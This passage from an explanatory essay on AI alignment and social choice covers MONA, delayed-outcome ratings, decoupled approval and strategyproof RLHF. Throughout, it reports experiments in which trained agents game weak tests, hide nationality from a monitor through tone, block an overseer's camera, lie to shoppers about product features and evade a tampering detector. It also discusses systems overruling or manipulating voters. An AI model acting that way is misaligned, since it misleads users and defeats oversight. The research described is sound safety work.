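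MONA still leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner, who worked on the method, said that an agent could seek high approval by bad means within a single step. MONA targets schemes that need several steps, so it does nothing about a chatbot that flatters a user in one reply.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for writing correct tests and for passing them, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that a useless program could pass them. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better, unseen tests. A model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer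 at the start so that training could improve it.

In another experiment, a model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English applicant with identical finances. It scored higher than would have been possible without knowing nationality, and the monitor rarely penalised it. The MONA model scored about as well as it could have without that information.

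The third experiment used a small grid world. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected the box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's judgments, they could still find a planning horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

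The method fails if the overseer's approval depends on results. In the loan task, the researchers judged each rewritten application by the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. The model learned to sway the copy with its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. In the city, an overseer who judged the reminders by simulating next June's poll would recreate the incentive MONA is meant to remove.

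Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by safety. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help if she had to finish the task herself, but this rules out plans she could not carry out. She can allow more plans by judging how useful the action would be if the agent continued. She could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might correctly bet on a high score without mentioning that the agent was cheating. Basing approval on simulated outcomes is riskier, and if approval depends on the actual final reward, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

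There is little evidence so far on how MONA performs when the approval comes from a model trained on examples. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used simple learned classifiers as overseers in the camera task. In the original researchers' published data, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases. Agents trained using MONA with a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with a learned overseer never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. It may have avoided cheating only because it had learned very little, and longer training could make it more useful or teach it to block the camera.

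MONA's main drawback is the loss of good plans that the overseer does not recognise as good. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol after a move that top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have disapproved of that move. Designers also have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be hard with a very capable system. Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of early 2025 did not yet need the method, because people could still detect and correct most cheating.

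### Ratings after the consequences

Raters who judge an action before they know its results have to predict those results, and a system can mislead them. The obvious remedy is to ask for their ratings later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who wants an 8K television may rate the conversation highly after hearing that one is in stock, then find out at home that the screen is not 8K.

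Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could expose people to harm. Liang and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the shopper's decision and its result, then asked for a rating. The simulation can contain errors, but the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating if its claims do not affect the predicted result. Designers can ensure this by keeping the conversation out of the information used to predict the result. The chatbot's words still affect what the shopper buys, but not whether the television has an 8K screen.

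During training, another language model rated the chatbot's conversations in place of people. When it rated them immediately, the chatbot's ratings rose but shoppers' outcomes got worse, and the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it rated them after the outcomes had been simulated, both the ratings and shoppers' outcomes improved. The researchers found similar effects with chatbots that recommended restaurants and courses.

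They then tested the trained shopping chatbots on 200 people, who had to find a product with a particular feature. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product had the feature. The benefit score was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a product with the feature, the score was the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid.

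| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why a developer who collected only immediate ratings would see no problem. The study is good evidence that later ratings can expose false claims about a product. But shopping is an easy case, because each participant had a clear requirement and could soon learn whether the product met it. Liang and colleagues say that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. In the city, a fair rating of an allocation might depend on how long each patient would have lived under a different rule, which nobody can observe.

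Collecting ratings later also provides no protection if the system has changed what the rater wants. If the city waits until June to ask residents about the reminders, they will already have adopted the hospital's view.

Farquhar and colleagues object that showing raters the outcomes of actions can bring back the multi-step cheating that MONA prevents, as it did in the loan task. They would keep foresight-based approval and use other methods against sycophancy. The better choice seems to depend on what the rater is likely to miss. A later rating is more informative if a chatbot might lie about a fact that will soon come out. But if a system could spend months arranging for the outcome to look good, that outcome is a poor guide to whether its first step was good.

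### Ratings the system could not have influenced

A system can also learn from judgments that its own behaviour did not affect. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that draws two actions independently from the same probabilities at each step. It carries out one and asks people to rate the other.

Suppose the city's system can send residents either a plain form or one that opens with praise. Residents who understood the purpose of the praise would give the plain form 6 out of 10 and the flattering form 4. But praise lifts their mood enough to add 3 points to whatever they rate. If they rate the form they received, the plain one gets 6 and the flattering one 7, so the system learns to flatter.

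Now suppose the system sends each form half the time and separately chooses which one to ask about. Ratings of the plain form average 7.5, because half of them come from residents in a good mood, and ratings of the flattering form average 5.5. The praise raises both averages equally, so the plain form keeps its lead of 2 points. Uesato and colleagues proved that tampering that raises all ratings by the same amount in this way has no effect, on average, on what the system learns.

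They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent had to collect apples. The distance between two movable blocks represented the agent's score, so the agent could tamper with its feedback by pushing the blocks. With ordinary training, it tampered in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. An agent that learned from step-by-step approval of its own actions tampered in 18%, mostly when it met the blocks on its way to the apples. When the approval was for an action drawn separately from the one the agent took, tampering fell to 6%. An agent whose training feedback was secure also tampered in 6%, so the remaining cases may have been accidental. With a different learning algorithm, the separation reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

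The researchers also tried penalising an ordinary agent during training whenever a detector caught it tampering. The detector had worked perfectly on an agent that had not trained against it. The agent trained with the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, and it then tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Separating the two actions works less well when an action raises only its own rating. Suppose the praise persuades residents that flattering forms are good but does not affect how they rate plain ones. If the system sends the flattering form one month in ten, that form's ratings average 4.3, below the plain form's 6. If the system already sends it nearly every month, its ratings average close to 7, above the plain form's. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still prevent tampering if such actions are rare enough at the start, but they have not proved it.

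The method also makes the raters' job harder, because they have to judge actions whose effects they never see. In the experiment, a program that had learned from the true rewards supplied the approval, and training took about 100 million steps. People could not provide nearly that many ratings, so developers would need a way to train the AI with far fewer.

Another design uses the ratings people would have given if the system had behaved differently. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that predicts the feedback it would have received under a fixed, harmless policy, and then acts to satisfy that feedback. For the city, that policy could be publishing plain figures without comment. Adding the line to the reminders might change what residents say in June, but it could not change what they would have said after seeing only the plain figures. The learning process is therefore uninfluenceable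 in Armstrong's sense.

The city never observes these counterfactual ratings, so the system has to predict them from how residents behave in other circumstances. That may be possible if residents respond to information in a stable way, but the predictions can take a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues mention a related design for question-answering systems that avoids the prediction. The system learns only from answers that nobody reads, which means nobody can use those answers.

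Counterfactual ratings can also make a system ignore good objections. Suppose residents notice that rule A is unfair to people with disabilities only because they see whom the system turns away. The system will discount their objection if they would not have noticed the unfairness from the plain figures. Everitt and colleagues warn of this danger, and add that an agent may still go too far to learn what people want, for instance by forcefully interrogating them. They suggest designing the agent not to resist changes to its learning process. The city could then switch off the counterfactual method and correct the rule directly.

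## How people can manipulate the ratings or the electorate

People can manipulate an AI system's values even if the system has no incentive to influence its raters. In 2024, Baum catalogued the ways people could do this. He defines manipulation as any action that changes society's combined values to suit whoever took the action. This definition is deliberately broad and includes both vote-rigging and teaching ethics, so manipulation in this sense is not necessarily wrong.

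### Rigging the process

People can manipulate the process while designing it or once it is in use. Either way, they can act on any of the three choices behind a vote: standing, measurement or aggregation. Baum gives these examples:

| | In the design | In use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None |

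The last cell is empty because Baum treats any change to the counting, even by a hacker, as a change to the design.

Gerrymandering means drawing voting districts to favour one side. In the medicine example, 51 residents prefer rule A (most years gained) and 49 prefer rule B (years gained and severity). Suppose the city divides them into five wards of 20 and adopts the rule that wins the most wards. If four wards each contain 11 supporters of B and the fifth contains the other five, the city adopts B by four wards to one.

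Designers can also manipulate the result without doing anything that looks improper. There are usually several defensible ways to choose the voters, the questions and the voting rule, so a designer can work out which would give the result she wants and justify it with respectable reasons. For example, a designer who favoured rule B could give votes to the 20 villagers who use the city's hospital, and truthfully say that the decision affects them.

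Even a routine decision about which raters to include can change many results. In experiments on existing feedback data, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment about harm on 18.6% of prompts. There are good reasons to exclude people who contradict themselves, but a developer who had seen both sets of results could pick the one she liked. Baum worries that developers could use a biased public process as cover, much as authoritarian governments use sham elections.

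### Killing the people who disagree

Suppose an AI system follows the combined values of everyone currently alive. Someone who wanted it to adopt a particular ethical view could kill everyone who held a different one. The survivors would all share the killer's view, and the system would act on it. In the city, killing three supporters of rule A would be enough to turn a 51–49 vote for A into a 49–48 vote for B.

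Baum thinks people are unlikely to kill others to change the electorate in ordinary cases, because murder is illegal and it would usually take many deaths. A very powerful AI could make it more tempting. He imagines one country that invests in AI research and another that invests in weapons. The first country builds the AI and designs it to follow the values of all living people. The second country then kills everyone in the first, and the AI serves the survivors. The attackers might also misjudge the danger to themselves. Governments had considered nuclear war for decades before scientists discovered that it could cause a nuclear winter, which would threaten the attacker's own population too.

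Past killings also affect whose values a system would find by polling people today. Indigenous peoples were once the only inhabitants of the Americas and are now a small minority there. Baum says they tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations than other populations do. A system that counts only living people therefore gives those values less weight than it would have without the genocide, though it is hard to say how much less because imported diseases also killed many Indigenous people.

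Less violent ways to keep people from voting include telling political opponents the wrong polling day and refusing employees time off to vote.

### Telling good influence from bad

Baum does not want to stop all influence on people's values, since that would rule out honest argument too. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad. He suggests three possible tests:

- Legal: does the existing social choice process, such as a democracy's laws, support or oppose the action?
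- Procedural: does the action improve or worsen how the process decides who counts, measures their values and combines them?
- Independent: is the action good or bad according to an ethical theory that does not depend on society's combined values?

The campaign for women's suffrage passes the procedural test if an electorate of men and women is better than one of men alone. If only living adults have standing, killing opponents neither passes nor fails that test, because the victims no longer count. It fails the legal test wherever a democratic process has outlawed murder. But in a dictatorship, where no such process produced the laws, it fails only the independent test. Baum takes this as a reason not to base AI ethics on social choice alone.

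He also argues that designers cannot derive the standard from society's combined values, because the standard affects those values. Suppose a leaflet campaign persuades five of the city's residents to switch from rule A to rule B, so that B now leads by 54 to 46. The city asks residents whether the campaign was fair, and everyone who supports A says no while everyone who supports B says yes. Residents would have condemned the campaign by 51 to 49 beforehand but approve of it by 54 to 46 afterwards, so somebody has to decide which vote counts.

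A defender of voting could reply that the city needs only fair procedures, not a complete theory of good influence. It could fix the list of voters in advance and keep counting the last recorded view of anyone who died, so nobody would gain by killing opponents. It could also give every voter the same checked figures and each side the same space to make its case. This would be easier with a small representative group. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest choosing such groups with methods developed for citizens' assemblies in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*.

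These rules would prevent many of the abuses Baum describes, and people who disagree about the medicine might well agree on them. But a fixed list does nothing about deaths before the city drew it up, and it excludes newcomers until the city draws up another. Equal information also requires someone to decide which claims are accurate and how many sides there are. If ten residents object that rule A is unfair to people with disabilities, the organisers must decide whether that counts as a third side. The reply is good practical advice, but it doesn't refute Baum, because somebody still has to choose the procedures without relying on the vote those procedures are supposed to protect.

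Baum mentions that designers could instead give an AI an ethical theory that does not depend on what people value, such as maximising happiness. They could also build an AI that mainly maximised happiness but followed society's values wherever this did not reduce happiness much, which would limit the damage a rigged vote could do. Someone could still manipulate a happiness-maximising AI, for example by changing how much happiness certain beings can feel.

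### Strategic voting

Voters can also manipulate the result by reporting false preferences to get an outcome they like better, which is called strategic voting. The Borda count, which standard reward models implicitly follow, allows this.

The city's 51 supporters of rule A rank A over B over C (sickest first), and the other 49 voters rank B over C over A. If everyone votes honestly, B wins. A's supporters can prevent this by falsely ranking B last.

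| How residents vote | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone is honest | 102 | 149 | 49 |
| A's 51 supporters put B last | 102 | 98 | 100 |
| Three of B's supporters also put C first | 102 | 95 | 103 |

In the second row, A wins. B's supporters prefer C to A. If they expect this trick, three of them can make C win by ranking it first. The city then adopts C, although all 100 residents prefer B to C.

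Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any voting rule worth having sometimes lets a voter gain by lying about her preferences, unless the rule uses chance. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that always choose a single winner, without chance, from any rankings the voters might hold. If at least three options can win, then either one fixed voter always gets her favourite of those options, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by lying.

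The theorem doesn't show how often such situations arise. A voter also needs some idea of how other people will vote, because a badly judged lie can backfire, as it did for A's supporters. Conitzer and colleagues note that people have less incentive to lie if they don't know the other votes or the voting rule. But they warn that designers often cannot guarantee that these will stay secret, just as they cannot keep a computer secure merely by hiding how it works.

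Paid raters may not care enough about the final model to vote strategically, but users or activists might. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters who understand how developers combine their answers can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) hypothesises that public rankings of language models have the same weakness, since many also implicitly use the Borda count.

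### Averages and medians

The theorem allows safe rules in special cases. With only two options, an ordinary majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Safe rules also exist for choices along a single scale, if each person wants the result to be as close as possible to her own position.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with scores from 0 to 10. One rater thinks an answer deserves a 3, and two others think it deserves a 6. If all three report honestly, the average is 5. If the first rater reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 she wants. The median, or middle score, is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0. If one of the other scores were above 6, she could change the median only by reporting a score above 6 herself, which would move it further from 3.

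Exaggeration also encourages other raters to exaggerate. The two raters who want a 6 can offset her 0 by each reporting 9, which brings the average back up to 6. The developer then has the scores 0, 9 and 9, none of which reflects a rater's real opinion.

The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far a score is from the middle, but that distance can be important when extreme scores are sincere. If 51 residents give an allocation 7 out of 10 and the other 49 give it 0, the median is 7 and the average is about 3.6. A city that used the median would miss that almost half its residents found the allocation intolerable.

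### Training on medians

A method is strategyproof if nobody can expect to get a better result by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that two existing methods for training on the preferences of several raters are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost worthless to the group. In the paper's example, a rater who disagrees strongly with everyone else pretends to care a great deal about a feature that doesn't matter to anybody, including her. This gives her enough influence to spoil the result for the others.

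They also proved that a method no rater can manipulate may serve the raters very badly. In the worst case, such a "strategyproof" method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit, where *k* is the number of raters, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater, whose favourite may be terrible for the others, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be nearly worthless to everyone.

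Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore designed a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature of an answer, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the margins of error leave a range of possible medians, the method chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case result across that range. A rater can still gain a little from lying because the estimates are imprecise. The limit on this gain halves when each rater answers four times as many questions.

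With enough raters and enough comparisons from each, the result approaches the best possible one. However, one part of the upper limit on the error grows with the number of raters. With ten times as many raters, each would have to answer about a hundred times as many questions to keep that part constant.

The guarantees depend on four assumptions. Each person's preferences must be a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows, and the comparisons must cover every kind of behaviour the system might learn. The system must be able to change any feature without affecting the others. The city's system cannot do this, because giving more doses to the severely ill usually means saving fewer years of life. The median weight must also be close to the average. If 80 residents don't care about severity and 20 care about it enormously, the median weight on severity is zero, so the preferences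 of those 20 have no effect on how the system treats severity.

### Voting on each decision, or drawing a name

In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues worked out how a rater can gain influence in ordinary RLHF. A rater who slightly favors treating the sicker patient over the one who would gain more years of life might choose the sicker patient in 60% of comparisons. If she chooses that patient every time, her answers are 50 percentage points from an even split instead of 10, so they have five times as much influence on the model. They proved that, under the standard model of how people choose, a rater always gains by exaggerating the strength of her preferences.

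One remedy is to count which option each person prefers but not how strongly they prefer it, so exaggerating does not help. In issue-by-issue voting, the designer works out which option each person would choose in every decision the system will face, then settles each decision by a separate vote. The rule can be a simple majority or any other rule under which an extra vote for an option never hurts it. People who lie about their preference can only move a decision towards the option they like less.

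Another remedy is random dictatorship, which follows the views of one person picked by lottery. A voter has no reason to lie, because her answer matters only if she is picked, and then honesty gets her what she wants. The designer has to fix everyone's chance of being picked before collecting their answers. This lottery is a form of issue-by-issue voting in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that both methods are strategyproof and choose what everyone wants when all voters have the same preferences.

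There is no limit to how much of the possible benefit the lottery can lose. It loses the most when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the actual loss using four sets of real choices, measuring benefit relative to tossing a coin for each decision and giving everyone an equal chance of being picked.

| Subject of the choices | Benefit lost by the lottery | Average gap between majority and minority | Choices correctly predicted |
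| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who should get a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine dilemmas | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The lottery loses more when people are more evenly divided, because it picks someone from the minority more often. A gap of 66 points corresponds to an 83–17 split, so the lottery would follow the majority 83% of the time. A majority vote on each decision is also strategyproof, and it would lose less wherever the majority's choice did the most good, but a permanent minority would be outvoted every time. In these data, when people's choices had almost no random error, the lottery spread the benefits more evenly than ordinary RLHF did, though some people still ended up worse off than they would have with a coin toss.

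The last column of the table shows how well the fitted preferences predicted choices not used to fit them. For the Moral Machine, the predictions were only slightly better than guessing, so the 41.8% is a rough estimate. The food data came from just 19 people. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that preferences are weighted sums of known features. They also tested a more flexible formula, which predicted the kidney choices slightly better. If the flexible formula was right, choosing what was best overall under the simpler one would have lost between 0.9% and 4.0% of the benefit across the four data sets.

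They also assume that the designer knows what mix of decisions the system will face and has already measured people's preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues study how those preferences are measured, a step in which a rater can exploit errors in the estimates.

### Fake accounts and poisoned feedback

A strategyproof rule stops people from gaining by lying, but they can still gain by voting more than once. If the rater who wanted a 3 opened two more accounts and gave the same score from each, the five scores would be 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median would fall from 6 to 3. In the lottery, someone with ten accounts has ten chances of being picked. Conitzer and colleagues call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can benefit from taking part under several names. They note that this property matters in online votes but not in a meeting where people raise their hands. The alternative is to check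 that each account belongs to a different person, which is harder if raters are supposed to stay anonymous.

Some attackers may want to corrupt a model and not care which honest preference wins. Researchers who study poisoned feedback usually assume that someone has falsified a certain fraction of the data, and look for training methods that work anyway. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests using voting rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count, modelling different groups of raters separately, and asking for more detailed feedback.

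Developers could also discard ratings that look suspicious, but an honest minority can look much like an organised attack. All 49 supporters of rule B put rule A last, just as members of a campaign against A would. A filter that removed their ballots would leave only the 51 residents who prefer A.

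## Following a vote literally, compared with learning from it

Every safeguard against rigged ratings requires someone to decide which ratings to trust. A city that does not want its AI system to make those decisions could have it follow votes literally, carrying out the winning option exactly as worded on the ballot.

### From ballot to instruction

People still have to make several decisions before the system can act, starting with what to ask. Governments face the same problem with referendums. In its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, calls for a clear and unbiased question that voters can answer with yes, no or a blank vote. The parts of a question must also be related, so that voters don't have to accept a provision they dislike to get an unrelated one they want.

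A ballot can contain a fully drafted rule or a question of principle, but only a drafted rule suits a system that follows votes literally. If residents voted yes to "Should the severely ill have priority?", the system would have to decide for itself how much priority to give them.

The city also has to decide how large a majority is needed to change the rule. In a vote between rule A (most years gained) and rule B (years gained and severity), A wins 51 to 49 under a simple majority. If a change required 60% of the vote, neither side would have enough, and whichever rule was already in force would stay.

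Then the city has to say how far the result binds the system. The Venice Commission wants voters to know beforehand whether a referendum is binding or only advisory. If the city's vote is binding, the system must follow the winning text from a fixed date, and its operators must not edit that text. The Commission also holds that some texts should never go to a vote, such as those contrary to human rights. The city could forbid a ballot on refusing medicine to members of one religion, though whoever set that limit would be imposing a value without a vote.

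Finally, the instruction has to lapse. It might expire after a year, when a later ballot replaces it, or when the shortage ends. Otherwise, the system could still be ranking patients when there is enough medicine for everyone. The city also needs to decide what happens after the instruction lapses. For example, doctors could take over until the next vote.

### What literal following gains and loses

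Anyone with the ballot text and the patients' records can check whether the system obeyed. If it gave a dose to a patient who would gain twelve years instead of one who would gain twenty, it broke rule A. To audit a learned theory, the city would have to examine the assumptions used to turn ratings into conclusions, and few residents could do that.

A literal system also has little discretion, so it can't act on a mistaken model of what people want. Residents can easily reverse its decisions, too. If they regret rule A, they can vote to replace it, whereas a learned theory might still reflect the old ratings until its developers retrained it.

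One disadvantage of following a vote literally is that it can give bad results in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a dose will spoil tonight, and the patient who would gain the most years from it is two days' travel away. Because the ballot didn't cover expiry dates, a strictly literal system keeps the dose for her and lets it spoil. Almost every resident would object to that.

Even a carefully drafted rule can be ambiguous. Rule A gives the dose to the patient who "would gain the most years". If one patient has a 40% chance of gaining 25 years and another is certain to gain eight, that could mean either of them. The first would gain ten years on average, but will probably gain nothing. The system can send every such question back to the voters, which makes patients wait, or answer it itself, which still requires discretion.

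Following votes literally can also leave the same people on the losing side every time. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that strict majority rule fails to treat such persistent minorities as political equals, because it overlooks the power that comes from numbers. If the 49 supporters of rule B also disagree with the other 51 people about ventilators and waiting lists, they could lose a dozen ballots in a row despite having equal votes. A ballot could include the option of dividing the doses between the two rules in proportion to their support, but the majority would have to vote for it. Learning from votes doesn't automatically solve this, since a theory fitted to everyone's average view can also disadvantage a minority.

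### Three votes that cannot all be obeyed

A literal system can receive contradictory instructions even if every voter is perfectly consistent. Suppose the city asks its hundred residents three yes-or-no questions.

| Residents | Guarantee a dose within a week to all severely ill patients? | Count kidney failure as severe illness? | Guarantee a dose within a week to patients with kidney failure? |
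| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | Yes | No | No |
| 33 | No | Yes | No |
| 33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Yes, 67 to 33 | Yes, 66 to 34 | No, 67 to 33 |

Every voter in the table holds consistent views. The first group wants a guarantee for the severely ill but doesn't think kidney failure is severe enough to qualify. The second group thinks it is severe enough but doesn't want a guarantee for anyone. Yet a system that followed all three results would have to guarantee doses to all severely ill patients, count kidney patients among them, and not guarantee doses to kidney patients.

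Legal scholars first noticed, in courts with several judges, that each condition for a decision can have majority support while a majority rejects the decision itself. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that the problem is much more general and called it the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree that they should do it only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can afford the loss. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three accept each condition, so a vote on each condition separately would approve the purchase.

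List and Pettit also proved that changing the voting rule cannot fully solve the problem. On linked questions like these, no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of results if it accepts any consistent set of answers from each voter, treats all voters alike, and decides every question in the same way, using only the answers to that question.

The city could let the first two votes decide the third, which would give kidney patients the guarantee even though 67 residents voted against it. If it follows the third vote instead, it has to break one of the other two. If it drops the result with the smallest majority, kidney failure does not count as severe, because only 66 residents voted that it does, while the other two majorities were 67. If the latest vote always prevails, the outcome depends on the order of the votes.

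Whoever draws up the ballot can therefore choose the outcome, even if every question is clear and unbiased. If the city asks only the first two questions, kidney patients get a guarantee, and if it asks only the third, they don't.

A system with a learned theory might look for the reasons behind the votes. Suppose it finds that the 33 residents who opposed any guarantee feared that doses would run out, and that the 34 who didn't think kidney failure severe had mild cases in mind. It could then guarantee doses to patients with advanced kidney failure while stocks last. Most residents might well be pleased. But nobody voted to limit the guarantee to advanced cases or to make it depend on stocks, and a system with different assumptions about the voters would have found a different compromise.

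### Whether the system still has a reason to manipulate

A system that follows a vote literally isn't rewarded for approval, but it may still have a reason to influence voters, depending on what its designers reward instead.

Suppose they score the system on the percentage of doses that auditors agree it allocated according to the winning rule. Rule C (sickest first) needs only a record of how ill each patient is, and auditors would accept 98% of the decisions made under it. Rule A needs estimates of how long people will live, which auditors often dispute, so they would accept only 90%. In a vote between the two, rule A wins by 51 to 49. If two of rule A's supporters switched to rule C, the system's score would rise by eight percentage points, so it has a reason to persuade them.

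Designers could adjust the scores so that a well-executed rule A earned as much as a well-executed rule C. They could also judge each month's allocation separately, giving no credit for what happens after the next ballot. If the system gains the same whichever option wins, it has no incentive to influence the vote. But a designer can rarely be sure of that, since one rule might be slightly easier to carry out in a way nobody noticed, so it is safer to also keep the system from drafting the ballot or informing the voters. Those would be its main ways to influence the vote, and the kidney ballot shows that a drafter can have a large influence without lying.

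This separation requires someone else to produce or check the survival figures, even though an AI system might be the city's best source for them. It is also hard to maintain if residents discuss the ballot with chatbots that run on the same underlying model.

Following a vote literally may make rigging it more rewarding, because the system will carry out the result however the winner obtained it. A system that treats votes as evidence can discount suspicious votes, although it might also discount honest ones by mistake.

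### Whether a vote has authority when it is wrong

The choice between obeying a vote and learning from it raises an older question about why democratic votes have authority. Some philosophers think they have it because voting is a fair procedure, and others because voting tends to find the right answer.

Estlund (1997), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, argues that fairness cannot be the whole explanation, because tossing a coin is just as fair. The city could choose between rules A and B by a coin toss, which would be quicker than a vote and treat every resident equally. One could object that a coin ignores what people think, so Estlund imagines that people discuss the options and then draw at random from those with at least one supporter. An option with one supporter has the same chance as an option with 99. This procedure is still fair, but most people would prefer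 a vote. Estlund thinks they prefer it because they expect voters to choose better than chance would.

In 1986, Joshua Cohen described a view of voting that gives correct answers a larger role. The view has three parts, according to *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (Schwartzberg, 2015). First, there is a standard of correct decisions that doesn't depend on how people vote. Second, voters express beliefs about what is correct by that standard, not about what they would personally like. Third, they adjust their beliefs in response to what others believe. Cohen was already growing sceptical of the view when he wrote the essay, and he later helped develop theories that emphasise public discussion.

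Cohen's account suits a system that learns from votes, because such a system treats each vote as testimony. But it requires residents to answer the right question. A woman whose father is severely ill might want rule B for his sake while believing that rule A is fairer, and her ballot doesn't show whether she was reporting her preference or her belief.

If a vote has authority only when it is correct, a confident system has a reason to overrule the voters. Suppose the city's system is 95% sure that rule B is right, and that each resident independently has a 60% chance of being right. Residents then choose rule A by 51 to 49. The result multiplies the odds on rule A by 2.25, but the system is still about 89% sure of rule B. If it acts on its best estimate, it will choose rule B despite the vote.

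In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) thinks anyone who reasons this way confuses being an expert with being in charge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He compares democratic decisions to jury verdicts. A jailer normally shouldn't release a prisoner who was convicted in a proper trial, even if the jailer believes he is innocent. The verdict binds the jailer even if it is wrong, partly because trials are much better than chance at finding the guilty. Estlund thinks the result of a vote has authority in a similar way when the procedure is fair and tends to produce good decisions.

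The city's system is in much the same position as the jailer. It could remain 89% sure that rule B is right and still allocate by rule A. Rousseau held that an outvoted citizen must conclude that she was mistaken. Estlund disagrees, because people can obey a decision without giving up their own judgment. A designer could likewise separate the system's beliefs from its actions. The system might publish its reasons for preferring rule B before the next ballot, though voters would then be getting some of their information from it again.

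Estlund's view doesn't support following a vote literally in every case. If all the residents had relied on false survival figures, the vote might have been no better than a coin toss. Estlund also accepts limits on how unjust a binding decision can be. He requires that the procedure be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and he doesn't count the views of people who want to dominate others as reasonable. Somebody has to decide where those limits lie and whose objections count.

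Another approach uses no independent standard of correctness. Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, holds that a decision is legitimate if the process was fair both politically and in how it handled knowledge. Schwartzberg sketches a similar position in which votes are judgments that deserve respect, without claiming that they track a correct answer. On either view, a system should consider whether everyone had access to the survival figures, but it could not overrule the result by appealing to a separate truth about the best rule.

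### Delegates, trustees and fair principles

Political theorists draw a similar contrast between two kinds of representative. A delegate does what voters tell her, while a trustee does what she judges best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgment as well as his hard work. A system that follows votes literally is a delegate, and one that acts on a learned theory is closer to a trustee.

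Voters can tolerate a human trustee's independence partly because they can question her and remove her at the next election. They may also have chosen her for her judgment. An AI trustee would need something equivalent, such as a regular vote on whether to keep its theory. *From Delegates to Trustees* reported that language models tend to fall back on their own default positions where experts disagree. This tendency would be a particular problem in ethics.

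Gabriel describes several ways to find principles that people with different outlooks could accept, rather than leave the choice to a majority's wishes or to the system's own moral judgment. One is to start from values that many cultures already share, such as human rights. Another is to use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and look for principles people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. A resident who didn't know whether she would be disabled might hesitate to support rule A, because it can count a life-shortening disability against her.

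These methods can protect minorities when following a vote literally would not, but they often leave the decision open. Human rights might rule out refusing medicine to members of one religion, but they are unlikely to settle whether twelve years for a severely ill patient outweigh twenty for a moderately ill one. People behind the veil might also disagree about how much risk to take. Gabriel's third method is voting and public discussion. He values it because it shows that people have actually endorsed a principle, which a prediction of what they would endorse can't show.

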